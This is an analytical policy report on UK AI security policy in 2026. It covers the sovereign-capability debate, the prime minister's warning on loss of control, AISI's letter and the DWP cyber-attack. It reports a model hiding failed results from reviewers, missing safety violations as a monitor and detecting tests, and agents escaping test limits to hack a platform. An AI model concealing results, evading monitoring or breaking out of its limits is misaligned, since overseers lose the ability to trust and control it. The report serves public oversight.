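In January 2026 the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the government had no agreed written definition of a sovereign capability. He told the committee that sovereignty had to do with "skills, capabilities and control over key infrastructure assets". He was satisfied with the work under way, including the screening of foreign investment.

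Several witnesses wanted definitions because they expected suppliers to let Britain down. Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore, warned that a partner could acquire a "strategic veto" over British forces by delaying software updates, components or permissions when Britain needed them. He wanted a framework to separate capabilities that required assured national control from those that could be shared. Crawford had just joined a defence start-up, which might gain from a preference for British suppliers, but the danger he described is real and applies to the Home Office's asylum summaries as well as to missiles. Sophia Gaston of King's College London wanted the state to go further and "pick winners". She said Britain was good at creating start-ups but bad at helping them grow, so foreign companies bought them.

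The committee largely agreed with these witnesses. In its March 2026 report, it found that the lack of clarity made it harder to plan research and investment and made small companies more vulnerable to foreign buyers. It asked the government for a written definition that included different levels of sovereignty, a statement of which technologies Britain would develop and to what level, and an order of priority.

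In its response, which the committee published on 24 June 2026, the government refused to produce a public list. Ministers wanted a "flexible approach" and argued that any list would go out of date and might reveal Britain's weaknesses to enemies and its strengths to competitors. They said companies could take their lead from the Industrial Strategy's eight priority sectors, the 17 areas covered by the investment law, and the Defence Investment Plan, which was about to appear.

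Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a detailed list, since an enemy could use it to learn which British systems stop working without a particular foreign component. But explaining what "sovereign" means reveals nothing about any system, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a definition. The government could also have published the definition and shown the list to the committee in private. Elsewhere in the same response, it offered the committee confidential sessions on progress.

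Finkelstein's evidence partly supports ministers on flexibility. He agreed that the strategy did not define sovereign capabilities clearly enough, but doubted that such a document was the best place to do so. He thought the work had to be continuous because rivals would keep moving. That would require staff, however, and he considered the government's ability to gather and analyse intelligence on science and technology "inadequate".

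The committee and ministers also differed over the United States. Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour member, had said at the November session that Britain's competitor in this field was the Americans, not the Russians. The committee wanted a plan to make Britain less dependent on America for nuclear and intelligence operations and conventional defence. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster had not accepted that the relationship needed "de-risking". In the response, ministers called the United States Britain's most important security ally but also spoke of moving away from "overdependence on any one state". They gave the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which is for start-ups, as an example of Britain building up its own strengths. Rethinking Security (2026), a network campaigning for a broader approach to security, concluded in July that the strategy's first year had brought the kind of international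 shocks it anticipated, and that these shocks called for "dynamic adaptation".

The committee found it particularly hard to establish who was accountable for technology. The science department, which the technology secretary heads, declined to send a minister to give evidence. The committee asked the government to name the minister responsible for each commitment in the strategy. Ministers replied that national security was "not the remit of one department or minister". They said they had assigned lead and supporting departments to specific objectives and required them to report on progress, but they did not publish the assignments. Outsiders therefore cannot check which minister has to deliver the third part of the AI agenda, though it is presumably the technology secretary.

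## November 2026: the prime minister's warning about human control of AI

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In 2023 Sunak had listed loss of human control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and the main AI commitments in the 2025 National Security Strategy did not mention it. Burnham treated loss of control as a problem for the coming year and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, to deal with it.

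### What Burnham told MPs

Liam Byrne had asked how ministers would defend the country against attackers who used AI and against AI that was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham asked MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human direction, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

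In a written statement, which the Prime Minister's Office published the same afternoon, Burnham described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He was less careful in person, telling MPs "We're at the tipping point", according to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026). The written version is closer to the evidence he had. AISI had told him that AI was speeding up the development of AI, but that nobody knew how far this would go.

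Burnham did not want "to create a sense that all is doom", and expected AI to bring huge gains in health research and productivity over the next decade. He credited Sunak, a Conservative, with setting up AISI, which he called "a global asset".

The prime minister's concern came partly from the companies. On 28 November he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. He told the committee that some people in the laboratories thought "intervention is needed". The Government Office for Science noted in 2023 that developers have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful. That was still true in 2026, but by then ministers could compare the companies' claims with AISI's own tests.

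### The letter from AISI

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to Burnham the day before the hearing, and he published their four-page letter that afternoon. They told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development".

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of the figures behind the warning. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. The OpenAI figure shows how heavily the company relies on agents but not how good their ideas are, since a failed experiment costs as much to run as a successful one.

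METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, has used Anthropic's internal data to study AI's effect on the pace of AI development. White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, summarised the findings in a letter to Byrne on 4 December. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

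These findings are strong evidence that AI is speeding up research, but they do not show AI doing it alone. AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's work in August, and de Zoete and Burnikell said it was highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. Still, that share was almost zero six months earlier, and such a fast rise gives a government little time to prepare.

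The directors worried about two trends that reinforce each other. If companies pass more of their research to AI, new models arrive sooner, testers have less time with each one, and people find it harder to monitor the systems doing the work. According to Faisal, the directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

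Present techniques are still useful, because training can make bad behaviour rarer and monitoring can catch some of what remains. But a safeguard that works 99 times in 100 is not very reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents at once.

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, illustrates the difficulty. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts. That rose to 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. The reasoning may have made bad behaviour look justified. This matters because developers already use AI to check AI, and they will have to do so more if people cannot keep up.

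In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently in ordinary use. The Government Office for Science had imagined testers facing this problem in one of its 2023 scenarios for 2030.

De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that, unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read both the conclusion and the caveat to MPs.

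### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 26 November had given Burnham a more immediate reason to talk about AI. The department pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other. Officials took its online services down as a precaution but continued to pay people. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* records that the platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online on 2 December, but the services for pensions and for personal independence payments, a disability benefit, were still offline.

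Ministers were inconsistent about how certain they were that the attackers had used AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) compares their statements. Burnham first told the committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street's written version said only that the speed and nature "suggested" it. Pat McFadden, who had presented the National Security Strategy in 2025 and now ran the department, told the Commons that his officials believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

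| Question | What the government had said by 1 December |
|---|---|
| Was it an attack? | Yes, and the department believed it was deliberate and malicious |
| Did the attackers use AI? | Burnham confirmed it, while Downing Street said the evidence suggested it |
| What did the AI do? | Not explained; it may have helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself |
| Who was responsible? | No suspect named |
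| Who judged that AI was involved? | No agency named |
| Did the attackers take personal data? | No evidence of it so far, though some affected systems held such data |

The attack on the department is therefore established, and the government's official view is that AI helped, but the public has seen very little of the evidence. The attack's speed is consistent with AI, but also with the ordinary automated scripts that hackers have used for decades, which are much faster than a person. The government may well have better evidence that it does not want to reveal during an investigation.

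Burnham also told the committee that GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers. Some of the rise may come from victims becoming better at recognising AI or more willing to report attacks, but this is unlikely to explain all of so large an increase.

The centre stressed that these attacks exploited familiar kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to get the basics right. In January 2026 the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed, and that it could not meet its target of protecting every public body from known vulnerabilities by 2030. Skilled human attackers could have exploited such weaknesses without AI, but AI probably makes them easier to find and use.

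The attack is an example of hostile use, and is not evidence of whether people are about to lose control of AI. Burnham discussed both dangers in one appearance, which made a rather abstract warning easier to understand but also made the two dangers easier to confuse. Better passwords and faster software updates will help protect the benefits system, but they will not stop a company from automating its research too quickly.

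The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability are relevant to both dangers. The institute compared closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

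A company can refuse to serve a criminal or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can do neither with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. So when AISI finds that a new closed model is much better at hacking, public bodies may have only about half a year to repair their systems before open-weight models with similar abilities are available to everyone. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. If the same gap applied to that model, comparable open-weight models would have been due by about November, though nobody has said that the attackers used one.

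After the attack, Burnham ordered an investigation into its cause, a review of the department by outside experts and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not clearly cover government services, and ministers proposed an amendment promising only a review of whether it should. The department whose services went offline might therefore remain outside the new rules.

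### The four guardrails

Burnham set out four principles, which his office called guardrails.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants |
|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in |
| Transparency | Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories |
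| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and developers keep it away from bad actors |

The guardrail on control is the most important and the hardest to satisfy. If AISI is right that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model does what its developers intend, no company can currently guarantee the guardrail's first half. A strict reading would therefore forbid the best models already on sale. Burnham presumably meant it as an aim, in which case governments will have to agree how close developers must come to meeting it. The second half, about noticing problems and stepping in, is more practical, since a developer can demonstrate that it can detect and shut down a misbehaving agent.

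Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in METR's report. Byrne had already written to the company to ask why. White replied that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give it to the committee, although White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder for others to verify.

There is a reasonable safety argument for keeping such material secret, because publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up everyone's work. But secrecy also protects a company's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. Independent verification would help if the experts could read everything and publish only their conclusions. METR's study came close to this, but it depended on Anthropic giving METR access, and a company with worse results could refuse.

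Under the guardrail on AI for good, developers should direct AI towards useful purposes, which few people would oppose. They should also, in Burnham's words, "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". This second aim is difficult to reconcile with open-weight models, whose developers cannot choose who uses them. Governments that took it seriously would have to restrict the release of the most capable open-weight models, including those that Chinese companies now give away.

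### The Manchester Compact

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of its agenda, and he now wanted the presidency to produce the Manchester Compact, based on the four guardrails. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where the United States would hand over the presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

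The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. It also requires agreement among fewer countries than Bletchley did. But the group works by consensus, and its members include Russia, which was not represented at Bletchley. Its declarations are also not legally binding.

The Bletchley Declaration had already recognised that AI could cause unintended catastrophe. A compact that repeated this would add little, so its value will depend largely on AISI's standards. A standard could specify which tests a model must pass before a company lets it direct research, or how quickly the company must report a model's escape from a test environment. Governments could check whether companies followed rules like these.

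Burnham told MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and that his principles were a starting point. King Charles had also been bringing people together to discuss the subject. A session at the palace was due later that day, after earlier discussions at Ditchley Park, a country house used for conferences. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants something firmer than a compact. On 18 November it called for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention is usually a treaty. It would be more useful than a compact if the major powers ratified it, but would probably take much longer than a year to negotiate.

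### The Cabinet committee and the money

Burnham will chair the new AI Cabinet committee himself, which gives it more authority than a group of junior ministers would have and gives the government a place to settle disputes between departments. It also partly answers the question Narayan avoided in February of who would coordinate the response to a loss of control, though the announcement did not assign the committee that task or name its other members. The committee's stated purpose was "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", the same double role that the science department has had since 2023.

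The prime minister had already given AI a more senior place in government. Narayan had become a minister who attended Cabinet, with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to a letter published by the House of Commons (2026) in September.

In his statement, Burnham also cited another £500 million that the Budget had provided for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review and is separate from the £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit.

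The statement did not divide the sum between the three purposes. Schools, hospitals and councils number in the tens of thousands, so protecting them could easily use most of the money. Even a fifth of it would be a large amount for testing, equal to all the funding for the original £100 million taskforce, but ministers have not promised that share. None of the three purposes is research into controlling more capable systems, which AISI's directors had described as an unsolved problem, although some of the testing work may contribute to it.

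### What changes in security and defence policy

The National Security Strategy of June 2025 had treated AI mainly as something that Britain needed and that other countries might withhold. Burnham was more concerned that the companies supplying it might lose control of it. The strategy therefore aimed to give Britain enough leverage to keep its access to AI models, whereas under the Manchester Compact the same suppliers would be asked to accept outside checks and perhaps to slow down.

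Less has changed on AISI. The strategy had promised to keep AISI and help it attract staff, a modest commitment that gave Burnham the advisers he relied on in November. He has not abandoned the rest of the strategy's agenda and still wants AI to improve public services and drive growth.

His statement does not mention the National Security Strategy, the Strategic Defence Review or the Ministry of Defence, so it is unclear whether ministers will revise either document. Departments look to these documents for their priorities, although a government can change its policy without rewriting them. In December 2026, the strategy still contained little about keeping control of AI.

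It is also unclear whether the guardrails cover the armed forces. Burnham addressed most of them to developers, and military systems would raise difficult questions about transparency and outside inspection. But he stated without exceptions the central principle that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". The ministry's 2022 policy lets people set a weapon's limits in advance, so someone who launches a one-way drone may be unable to intervene after its radio link fails. That would breach the guardrail on control if it applied to the armed forces.

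Ministers could defend an exemption by arguing that an enemy would not respect the guardrails, but other countries would probably claim the same exemption for their own forces. Some of the most dangerous systems would then fall outside the compact. In its 2026 investment plan, the Ministry of Defence promised new policies on dependable and responsible AI, which would be a natural place to state whether the guardrails apply.

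### Whether Britain will pass a law

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers would seek common standards through the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law in the UK, despite pressure from Parliament.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, sounded more sceptical on the BBC four days later. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that a legal step that left Britain without access to frontier models "would be counterproductive". Reynolds thought this was not something "any one country could pass a law for", because companies develop the best models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he spoke after a week of warnings from the prime minister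 and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

Reynolds is right that Parliament cannot slow down a laboratory in California, but his point is weaker against more modest laws. The committee had recommended combining rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation. A duty to report incidents that affect people in Britain is much less likely to drive a company away than a limit on training. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply to at least some of its work.

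Britain's position at the G20 is also awkward if it asks other countries for prompt incident reports and independent checks that it does not require at home. Ministers could reply that a British law would be more useful as part of an international agreement, since companies would then face similar rules everywhere and have less reason to avoid Britain. This is a reasonable argument for waiting a year, but it is weak if the delay is indefinite.

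### Doubts about Britain's influence

Britain has little power to bring about the compact, since most leading developers are beyond the reach of British law and the White House had shown in September how easily it could interrupt AISI's access to new models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI the next month as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI needs the companies' cooperation, but its findings are now among the best arguments for regulating them.

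Burnham replied that Britain could bring others together. He thought the companies were ready for rules, and referred to the guardrails as "President Trump's phrase", perhaps to suggest that Washington could accept the idea. Amodei's statements give some support to his view of the companies. In September Amodei had called for companies to "pace the frontier", and in the week of the hearing he published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which goes further than anything Burnham proposed. Amodei's position also weakens the fear that every developer would punish a country for legislating. However, he was not necessarily thinking of British law, and a leading company might gain from limits that also held back its rivals.

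Ministers do not seem to have agreed how far to go. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address. Kendall had rejected calls for a pause in AI development in April, and after Burnham's warning Reynolds still spoke mainly about keeping access to the newest models. These positions are compatible with the four guardrails only if the compact lets companies continue at roughly their present speed, which is a large part of the problem if AISI's directors are right.

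The AI companies' closeness to government has also caused concern. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak before Bletchley and written Starmer's AI plan, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the public research funder ARIA. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Britain may need people with inside knowledge of the companies to negotiate with them, but it will find it harder to present itself as an independent judge if those people also work for the companies.
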